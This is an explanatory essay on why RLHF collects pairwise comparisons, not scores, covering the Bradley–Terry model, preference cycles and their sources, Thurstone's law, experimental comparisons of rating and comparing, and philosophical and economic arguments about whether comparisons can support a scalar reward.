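# Why people compare options instead of scoring them, and whether intransitive preferences undermine reward learning from pairwise comparisons

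## Comparisons, scores and preference cycles

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two options is better, without scoring either. Psychologists and statisticians have long used such comparisons to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of a wine. Developers of AI language models now use them to train chatbots, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers two at a time. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a single score, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

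A developer could ask people to give each answer an absolute score (or rating) on a scale such as 1 to 5. Ratings are cardinal, meaning they record how much better one answer is than another, while comparisons are ordinal and record only which answer is better. Most developers collect comparisons anyway, largely because people can often pick the better of two answers even when they can't explain or measure the difference.

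Unlike ratings, comparisons can also form a cycle, in which a person or group prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that gives each answer one number cannot reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. How much this harms reward learning depends on what causes the cycles and how often they occur.

### From a prompt to a trained model

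The mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student asking a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The good answer drafts a polite message with an apology, an explanation and a new date. The bad answer advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. We can call the good answer A and the bad one C, and add an answer B that apologises but offers no date.

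A labeller, usually a contractor, now compares these answers two at a time and picks the better one, so three answers make three pairs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common interface with a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the labeller chose. Both answers may be wrong, because the label records only that the labeller thought one was better than the other.

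Some developers ask for a ranking instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the system that preceded ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so none can arise within a single labelling task. Cycles can still arise when different labellers judge the same answers, or when one labeller judges the pairs separately.

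The reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. It takes in the prompt and one answer. Training adjusts its parameters until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. It can then score answers that no labeller has seen.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert recommends a simpler alternative, rejection sampling, as a baseline. This method generates 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one for each, and trains the chatbot on the selected answers. Both procedures need one number per answer because they have to average scores or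 find the largest.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Equal scores give a 50% chance that the judge picks A. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

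Zeng and colleagues set out one way to motivate the formula, in which a judge perceives each answer's score plus some random noise and picks the answer with the higher total. If the noise is independent for each answer and follows the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable. For a single comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

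loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training lowers the average of this over the whole dataset.

Suppose 75% of labellers prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to C. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, so setting r(C) = 0 gives r(B) = 1.10 and r(A) = 2.20. These scores also predict the result for A and C, a pair that nobody has compared: the odds of A over C should be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. The loss on a new label is 0.11 if the labeller picks A over C and 2.30 if the labeller picks C, so the unexpected choice changes the scores much more. No labeller stated how much better A is, and the size of the gap comes entirely from how often people agree.

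Scores of 102.20, 101.10 and 100 would fit these choices equally well, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Comparisons therefore determine the scores except for an added constant, which the developer has to choose by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

The constant doesn't affect training either. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal result of the reinforcement learning step, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A, B or C and β is 1, the weights are 9, 3 and 1, so the trained chatbot gives A 69% of the time, B 23% and C 8%. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all three weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are converted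 to probabilities. The gaps between scores do affect the result, and a smaller β magnifies their effect. Halving β squares the weights to 81, 9 and 1, which raises A's share to 89%.

### Transitivity and cycles

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle breaks this rule by running A over B, B over C, C over A. To reproduce the cycle, scores would have to satisfy

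r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A),

which would make r(A) larger than itself. The obstacle has nothing to do with the logistic function or the size of the reward model. As Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), point out, any theory that assigns real numbers to options requires transitive preferences, because the real numbers are themselves in transitive order.

The usual justification for scoring options with a single number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It derives a utility function from four conditions on preferences: completeness (the person can compare any two options), transitivity, continuity and independence. The last two matter chiefly for choices between gambles. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a scalar reward, then argues that essentially none of its conditions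 hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive for complex answers.

When a judge has compared every pair in a set without ties, any cycle of more than three options includes three that form a cycle themselves, so there is no need to search for longer cycles separately. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) gives this as the reason statisticians measure inconsistency by counting cycles of three, called "circular triads".

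Judges do not always choose the same way twice, so researchers also need a version of transitivity for probabilities. The most common is weak stochastic transitivity: if a judge chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then the judge chooses A over C at least half the time. Bradley–Terry implies a stronger property, as the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes. Under the same conditions, the chance of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two chances. In the example above, the chance of choosing A over C is 90%, and the larger of the other two is 75%.

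In terms of odds, the restriction is that multiplying the odds around the circle always gives 1 under Bradley–Terry, whatever the scores. In the example, A over B is 3 to 1, B over C is 3 to 1, and C over A is 1 to 9, so the product is 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. If majorities favour A over B, B over C and C over A, all three odds exceed 1 and so does their product, which means no set of scores can match all three. When the three majorities are equal, the fit gives all three answers the same score.

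### Where an observed cycle can come from

A cycle can appear in the data even if nobody has circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish preferences that merely vary from preferences that are structurally inconsistent, and Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, also separates random error from both.

Error is the least interesting source of preference cycles and probably the hardest to rule out. A labeller with a consistent ranking can still misread an answer, forget what the first one said, or press the wrong button. If they rank A above B and B above C, one slip when comparing A and C is enough to create a cycle.

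Pooling is different, because it produces cycles from judges who make no mistakes at all. The classic case carries the name of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied majority voting. Take three voters, or three labellers, with these rankings:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-thirds majorities form a Condorcet cycle, although each voter's own ranking is transitive. No option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that a majority prefers in each pairwise comparison with another option.

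When a three-way cycle comes from pooling individual rankings, its three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three shares add up to at most 2. Random errors that are equally likely in either direction pull each majority towards one half. Neither pooled rankings nor careless labelling could therefore explain a dataset with three majorities of 80% in a cycle.

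Pooling one person's choices across occasions can also produce a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who offered her adviser two meeting places at a time. Over 30 offers of each pair, the adviser chose the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The adviser taught in three different buildings and picked whichever place was closer to where she was teaching that day. Her ranking was transitive on every occasion but changed with the day of the week.

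Pooling criteria instead of voters can produce the remaining source of cycles, one person's stable circular preference. Suppose A, B and C rank in the same rotating pattern on accuracy, tone and brevity, and a labeller always picks the answer that wins on two of the three criteria. This labeller will consistently choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

Birnbaum tests for such preferences with gambles. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds: X pays 15, 15 or 3; Y always pays 10; Z pays 27, 5 or 5. Someone who always takes the gamble more likely to pay the higher prize will choose X over Y (X wins with probability 2/3), Y over Z (2/3 again) and Z over X (5/9). The rule is simple and not obviously foolish, and following it without error produces a preference cycle.

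### How many cycles error alone produces

Before anyone reads meaning into a count of cycles, they need to know how many would appear if every judge had a consistent ranking and merely slipped now and then. Let the true ranking be A, B, C, and let the judge err with probability p on each of the three pairs, independently. The eight possible patterns of answers include two cycles:

- The judge gets A over B and B over C right but wrongly picks C over A. This has probability (1 − p)² × p.
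- The judge gets both neighbouring pairs wrong and the outer pair right, which gives B over A, C over B and A over C. This has probability p² × (1 − p).

The sum is p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p). *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula, which has a separate error rate for each pair and reduces to this one when the rates are equal.

Two independent labels on the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

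| Error rate p | Triples that form a cycle | Repeated labels that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.75% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 42% |
| 0.5 (a coin-flipper) | 25% | 50% |

Error alone should produce cycles at half the rate at which labels disagree, and disagreement is easy to measure. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all of the remaining 27% were error at one common rate, labellers like these would produce cycles in nearly 14% of triples when they judged the three pairs separately, even if none of them had circular preferences.

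Real error rates vary, with judges making more errors when answers are similar in quality, and Bradley–Terry accounts for this. With the scores from the worked example, a judge picks the lower-scored answer 25% of the time for each neighbouring pair and 10% of the time for the outer pair. A cycle then appears 11.25% of the time, and its two directions are equally likely. A strong surplus in one direction would therefore be evidence against Bradley–Terry, but it would not prove that preferences are circular, because Birnbaum notes that random error can also produce such a surplus.

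Repeating the comparisons is more informative. With p = 0.1, taking the majority of three independent labels on each pair cuts the error rate to 2.8% and the expected share of cycles from 9% to 2.7%. A stable circular preference would remain, as would a Condorcet cycle in a large population of labellers, because extra labels only make the three majorities more certain.

A low count of cycles is weaker evidence than it looks, because many errors don't produce a cycle. If each comparison has a 10% chance of error (p = 0.1), about 27% of triples contain at least one error, but two thirds of those still form a transitive, wrong ranking, so counting cycles misses them. Even someone who has no preferences and answers by flipping a coin gives transitive answers on three triples out of four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that other random ways of choosing among three options are also transitive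 with fairly high probability. They warn that a small number of cycles doesn't establish that people have a fixed ranking and only occasionally make mistakes.

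## The case for asking people to compare

People who prefer comparisons to scores tend to make two claims at once. The measurement claim is that labellers are right, or at least consistent, more often when they pick the better of two answers than when they rate each answer separately. The grounding claim is that the comparative judgement is basic and any score derives from it.

Someone can accept the measurement claim without the grounding claim. They would hold that each answer has a real quality and that comparing measures it better than scoring does, as a balance detects a small difference in weight that the hand would miss. Someone who accepts the grounding claim thinks comparisons are basic, with no underlying quality to measure. The difference matters when preferences cycle. If comparisons measure a real score, at least one comparison in every cycle is wrong. If comparisons are basic,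 a cycle might accurately record what someone prefers, and the mistake would be trying to summarise it in scores.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The theory behind the measurement claim is much older than reward models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone asked how to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting.

He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. An observer who looks at the same page of handwriting on two occasions may see more excellence in it on one than on the other. Thurstone gave each specimen a scale value S, the degree of excellence the observer sees most often, and a dispersion σ, the standard deviation of the fluctuations around it. In a comparison, the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Specimens of nearly equal quality will often change places and very unequal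 ones almost never will, so the frequency of each choice shows how far apart they are. The law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve (50% gives 0 and 75% gives 0.67), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations.

The full law has so many unknowns that, even if r is the same for every pair, solving the equations takes at least five specimens, whose ten pairs give ten equations for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore worked through a series of simplifications. Case V, the simplest, assumes equal dispersions and no correlation, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = 1.41σ × x₁₂. In the earlier example, 75% of labellers prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Each gap is then 0.95σ, A and C are 1.91σ apart, and Case V predicts that 91% will prefer A to C. Bradley–Terry, which differs from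 Case V only in the shape of the noise, gave 90%.

The correlation r suggests one reason why comparing might be more accurate. Thurstone imagined an observer in a generous mood, who sees slightly more excellence in both specimens. The mood's effect cancels when the observer chooses between them. If the better specimen is one dispersion ahead and the fluctuations are independent, the observer picks it 76% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to 84%, and 0.9 raises it to 99%. Scores given on different days don't share a mood, so sorting by those scores puts the better specimen first only 76% of the time.

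Thurstone also described the opposite effect, contrast, in which a good specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Contrast makes r negative and exaggerates the difference between the specimens. He expected it to be strong for simple things such as lifted weights and slight for complex ones such as handwriting, and he thought it safe to set r to zero for complex specimens. If he was right, shared moods don't help much with complex specimens either, and any advantage of comparing them must have another source.

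Thurstone wrote that "the psychological scale is at best an artificial construct", and he spaced it so that the fluctuations would form a bell curve. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he adds that no objective standard makes any single judgement correct, so the law deals only with proportions of similar judgements. For a theory of measurement, this is surprisingly close to the grounding claim.

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment describes one observer who judges the same pairs many times. He extended it to groups that don't divide into camps with different biases about certain features of the specimens. The three rotating rankings behind a Condorcet cycle divide a group in this way.

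### Comparing and scoring the same things

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the measurement claim directly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of seven tasks had 100 subjects, who were randomly given one of two versions. Subjects in the scoring version answered every question with a number, such as the distance between two cities. Those in the comparing version saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. To make the results comparable, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, counting a tie as half an error.

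| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
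| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of image search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

*These two tasks have no correct answers, so "error" is the rate at which subjects disagreed with one another.

Comparing had the lower error in all seven tasks. The gap was largest for distances, where sorting people's estimates did little better than guessing at random. But the gaps were only two and five percentage points for the taglines and search results, the tasks closest to what labellers do for chatbots. With about 50 subjects per version, a gap of two points could easily be chance. The times are for a whole task, and each comparison covers two questions with one answer, so part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers.

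The researchers converted each subject's own numbers into comparisons, so a subject who overestimated every distance by half would still have ordered the distances correctly. The extra error therefore comes from inconsistency within a person. Comparisons also avoid the problem developers face when they pool ratings from generous and harsh raters.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two options by scoring both in their heads and then checking which number is larger. If they did, comparisons should never beat scores, because anyone who has the scores can sort them to get comparisons, and no manipulation of a dataset can add information about the thing it measures. This limit is a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. The subjects who compared cities were using some other process, and it made fewer mistakes.

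Fewer mistakes per judgement might still not be enough, because each comparison also tells the researcher less. A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, and a comparison can take two. Shah and colleagues worked out when lower noise makes up for this. Suppose there are d items of unknown quality and a large budget of n judgements. If people score every item equally often, and their scores have noise with standard deviation σc, the average squared error per item is

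dσc² / n.

Suppose they instead compare every pair equally often, following Thurstone's Case V with noise σo. The error of the best possible estimate, in the worst case, then lies between

0.0008κ × dσo² / n and (5/κ²) × dσo² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σo) × (1 − Φ(2B/σo)), Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and B is a limit on how far any item's quality can be from the average.

The number of items and the number of judgements enter both formulas in the same way, so increasing either doesn't favour one method. Which method is better depends on the noise, and comparing is better whenever its noise is low enough.

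It is harder to say how low. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the upper bound is never below 80 × dσo²/n, so the theorem guarantees that comparing does better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons. It guarantees that scoring does better only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Most real cases probably fall between these thresholds, where the theorem doesn't establish which method is better.

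Comparisons can also have too little noise to train a reward model. If they had none, the better item would win every time, and nobody could tell a narrow win from a wide one. A developer who only wants a ranking doesn't need that information, but training a reward model also requires knowing how far apart the items are.

Shah and colleagues suggest trying both scoring and comparison on a few items whose true values are known, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing between them. When they fitted the models to their own data, comparisons gave better estimates in the tasks where comparison noise was low enough.

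Matters of taste have no true values to check a ranking against, but researchers can ask people which ranking matches their preferences. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 workers judge ten famous paintings by giving them one to five stars, by giving them any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. Each worker then saw the three resulting rankings, without being told which method had produced each one, and said which best reflected their preferences. Excluding ties, 243 workers chose the ranking from their comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers.

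This is good evidence that comparisons capture taste, but the methods weren't tested on equal terms. Workers gave 45 answers when comparing paintings and only ten with each of the other methods, and the comparisons took longer in total. A five-star scale also can't rank ten paintings without ties. Workers tended to favour whichever method they had used last, though comparisons came out ahead in every order.

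### When people cannot say why

The usual reason for preferring comparisons in RLHF is that labellers often can't explain their choices. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To rate an answer 4 out of 5, a labeller needs to know what a 4 looks like. That standard has to come from written criteria or from memory.
2. Written criteria are only as good as someone's ability to put the reasons into words. If nobody can fully say what makes an answer good, the criteria will leave something out.
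3. A remembered standard has to stay put over hundreds of answers. A labeller who has just read ten bad ones may start giving 4s to mediocre ones, and probably won't notice.
4. In a comparison, the other answer takes the place of the standard. It is right there on the screen, so the labeller doesn't have to describe it or remember it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, reached a similar view by imagining himself as the rater. He found he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was. His rating would depend on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done, and he couldn't tell either from the option alone.

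He also pointed out that useful ratings have to be both sensitive and consistent. They must be sensitive because a system has no incentive to make a small improvement if the rating stays the same. They must be consistent because a rating of 0.71 today and 0.70 tomorrow means nothing if the rater's standard moves by 0.05 overnight. It is hard to have both. The problem is worst early in training, when every output is bad and an honest rater would give them all the lowest mark. A comparison can still pick out the less bad of two. (Christiano knew that comparisons might run in a circle, and proposed treating them as a game between two players in that case.)

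Labellers who compare options don't need to fix a level on the scale, but they still need to agree on what the scale measures, or at least the developer needs to know that they don't. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the observer is judging, and "better" is vague. One labeller may pick the draft email with the nicer apology, while another picks the draft that offers a new date.

Schools have tried the idea on a large scale through comparative judgement, in which teachers read two essays at a time and choose the better one overall, without marking either against a rubric. Software then fits a scale to the choices, using a descendant of Thurstone's model. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company has assessed nearly three million pieces of writing this way since 2017, and its human judges agree with each other about 85%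 of the time. The company also cites a study by Ofqual, England's exams regulator, in which comparing was as accurate as having two people mark each script and took half the time.

The 85% is higher than the 73% for OpenAI's labellers, but the figures aren't really comparable. Essays by different pupils can be far apart in quality, whereas a labeller often sees several answers from the same model.

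In a trial in late 2009, 54 judges compared 1,000 primary school scripts. After 16 judgements per script, the reliability of the scores was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the scores contained no random error. The software chose pairs adaptively, matching scripts with similar estimated scores, and Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello have since questioned whether this makes the scores more reliable. In any case, a score based on 16 people's judgements should be more reliable than a single examiner's mark.

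No More Marking sells assessments based on comparison, so it has a financial interest in the claim that people are bad at absolute judgement. It supports the claim with a game that uses eight shades of purple. Most players get fewer than half right when they judge each shade separately, but get all eight right when they compare them. One reader objected that nobody has spent years learning to identify numbered shades of purple, whereas an experienced teacher has read thousands of essays and remembers a standard. The objection seems right, so the argument applies mainly when judges can't rely on a remembered standard because they are new to the material or it keeps changing. Chatbot answers keep changing because each round of training produces better ones.

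Most of the psychological evidence that people don't know their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* reviews experiments that tested whether people could report what had changed their behaviour. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so shifted towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and seemed unaware that it had changed.

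Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by offering a plausible cause, not by looking inward and observing the real one. Their explanations tend to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A labeller who rejects an email because it offers no new date can probably say so, and a rubric would work well enough there. Comparisons should help most with qualities such as tone, where the causes are harder to notice.

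In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed. They write that it may be the most cited article in recent consciousness research, yet they knew of no research programme that continued its work. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one of the supporting studies found that its subjects did have some access to their reasons.

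*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) is a more recent critique of the paper's best-known experiment, in which shoppers choosing among identical stockings tended to take the ones on the right but did not mention position when they explained their choice. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that people can fairly be expected to introspect only on the process. Even if this is correct, it doesn't help anyone write a rubric, because a rubric has to list the causes, which are the features that make people prefer one answer to another.

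The stocking experiment is a problem for this argument, though, because the shoppers were comparing, and the order of the stockings on the table still drove their choices. People who don't know their own reasons can't filter out the bad ones, however a researcher collects their judgements.

Asking for reasons may even make judgements worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with a panel of experts than students who simply tasted and rated. Agreement with experts may not be the right test of a preference for jam. More importantly for the argument here, both groups gave ratings, so the study is a reason not to demand explanations from labellers, but not a reason to prefer comparisons to quick, intuitive ratings.

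Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge* (2004) separates limits on self-knowledge that come from motives, such as repression, from those that come from how the mind works. A labeller has little motive to hide from themselves why they liked an email, so only the second kind should matter here. Those limits make step 2 of the argument plausible but have no bearing on step 3. The case for comparing rather than rating therefore depends on the drifting standard, and the evidence for that is Shah and colleagues' error rates and the experience of the schools.

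### Training on comparisons and on scores in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the one they preferred. A reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley–Terry rule, with the added assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. The method could teach behaviour that people recognise but can't demonstrate or write a reward for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

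They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They reported this as an impression from their work and gave no figures. They did measure the effect on training, using a program in place of the human. The program had access to the true reward for every clip. In one condition it picked the clip with the higher reward, and in the other it gave the exact reward for each clip, which the reward model then learned to predict.

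On the simulated robots, with 700 labels per task, comparisons worked much better. On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels per game, the two conditions often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

This seems odd, because the exact scores contained all the information in the comparisons and more. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the robots' rewards varied so much in size that they were hard for the network to predict, whereas learning from comparisons only required it to get the order right. In the Atari games they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the difficulty. If they are right, the advantage came from how neural networks learn, not from human judgement, because no human gave a score in either condition. Rescaling the scores might have closed the gap. The result helps to explain why the field settled on comparisons, but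 it provides little evidence about whether today's labellers should rate or compare.

### Whether comparison is more basic than scores

Philosophers who treat comparison as basic have reasons unrelated to noise. Chang's *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* (2012) defends comparativism, the view that a choice is justified by how the alternatives compare with respect to what matters in that choice. If someone is choosing between writing novels and practising law, and what matters is their own well-being, they have most reason to choose the career that is better for it. If the two careers could not be compared at all, neither choice would be justified.

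Chang argues, in part, that choices aren't justified by default. Brushing your teeth is legal simply because no law forbids it, but practical reason covers everything we do intentionally, so an action needs something in its favour. Chang thinks a comparison with the alternatives supplies it. The philosopher Joseph Raz disagrees. He argues that if a banana and a pear can't be compared, there is sufficient reason to choose either, and you may take whichever you want. Chang replies that Raz treats practical reason too much like the law.

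Whoever is right, this dispute has no bearing on how to collect labels. Chang stresses that comparativism is about what justifies a choice, and that a person need not compare anything while deciding. Someone who rated both careers separately and chose the higher-rated one would be just as justified, provided it really was the better one.

Comparativism also doesn't imply that comparisons will fit on a scale. Chang imagines tasting rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet and finding neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, any improvement to the rocky road, such as adding marshmallows, would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the improved rocky road can be tastier than the original and still not tastier than the sorbet. Numerical scores can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A labeller who has to choose between such options will record a preference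 they don't have. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the data.

Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that anyone who knew, for every pair of things, whether one was better than the other would know everything there is to know about goodness. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Width, by contrast, has an absolute zero, so saying that an electron has zero width means more than that nothing is narrower. Broome argues that goodness has no absolute zero of this kind that matters for ethics.

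This fits the Bradley–Terry model rather well. Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant, so they can't show where good answers end and bad ones begin. If Broome is right, no such point exists, and we can only compare answers with further alternatives, such as giving no answer at all.

Broome's view still leaves room for scores, because he allows that betterness may be cardinal, so that it makes sense to ask how much better one thing is than another. He also holds that betterness is transitive as a matter of logic, like "taller than" or any other comparative. If he is right, the preferences in a cycle can't all match what is actually better. But he separates betterness from preference, and doesn't assume that it is good for people to get what they prefer. So his argument can't show that labellers' preferences are transitive, or that a reward model fitted to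 them measures how good the answers are.

Some comparisons may also have no definite result. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Broome thinks it can be vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a shade of orange is redder than a shade of purple. If the same is true of chatbot answers, labellers could split evenly over a pair without any of them making an error.

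The version of the grounding claim closest to RLHF comes from rational choice theory, which bases a person's preference ordering on comparisons between pairs of options. *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) calls this the orthodox approach and traces it to von Neumann and Morgenstern, among others. Its appeal is largely practical, since choices are easy to observe and lead directly to a ranking.

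Jian objects that seeing one option can distort a person's judgement of the other. In one example, a snobbish buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. Next to a very cheap Kia, a Jaguar seems to qualify, so the buyer takes it. Without the Kia for comparison, the Jaguar no longer looks so expensive, and the buyer is disappointed. Rating each car separately would have avoided the mistake. This is Thurstone's contrast effect, though Thurstone expected it to be slight for complex specimens. Jian's examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often contrast changes which option people pick. But this kind of distortion can leave all of someone's preferences transitive, in which case counting cycles wouldn't reveal it.

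## The case for asking people to score as well

Even if labellers never made a mistake, their comparisons would leave out how much better one answer is than another. Some researchers think a developer can't choose well between chatbots without that information. Others doubt that a comparison measures a preference the labeller already had. Seeing two answers together can change which one labellers prefer, and without a "tie" button they have to choose even when they have no preference.

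### How much better one answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons are the wrong kind of data for making trade-offs between prompts. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot whose answers differ on only two prompts. On a question about a medicine, version 1 gives the right dose and version 2 gives a dangerous one. On a request for a birthday message, version 2 writes something slightly livelier. Labellers who compare the answers record one win for each version, and the developer can't tell from these wins that the medical answer matters far more. If version 2 also has the better style on a third prompt, it wins two to one.

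Trade-offs like this are hard to avoid, because every answer comes from the same set of parameters. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

They then prove that no algorithm can always make these trade-offs correctly from comparisons alone. The proof is short:

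1. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on every prompt.
2. One cares more about the medical question and prefers version 1 overall. The other cares more about birthday messages and prefers version 2.
3. Both would label every comparison identically, so an algorithm that sees only the labels has to give them the same version.
4. One of them therefore gets the version they like less.

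Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

But the proof assumes labels without noise, and Bradley–Terry infers the strength of a preference from how often noisy labels agree. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone prefers an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry would treat the two improvements as equally important. This objection seems right, and more careful labelling wouldn't fix the problem. They also object that most datasets compare each pair only once, which leaves no frequency to measure. That is less of a problem than it sounds, since a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once.

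Their remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If the labeller names an amount w, the reward model learns to match it by minimising

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

They prove that with enough of these labels, the procedure always finds the best available model. The theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same whatever the labeller is buying. It also assumes that the developer's preferences between models meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, including transitivity, so it doesn't cover a developer whose preferences cycle.

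Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than only comparing them. One pair got a value of 6.34, because one answer explained some common data structures and the other was just the error message "#NAME?". Another pair, two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", got 0.13. These amounts are what the labellers said they would pay, since nobody actually paid.

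A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices. The amounts therefore aren't pure noise, though a model trained to predict amounts should be better at it than one trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum also object to Bradley–Terry because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair. Across thousands of different pairs, the amounts could have almost any distribution, depending on which answers the developer sampled.

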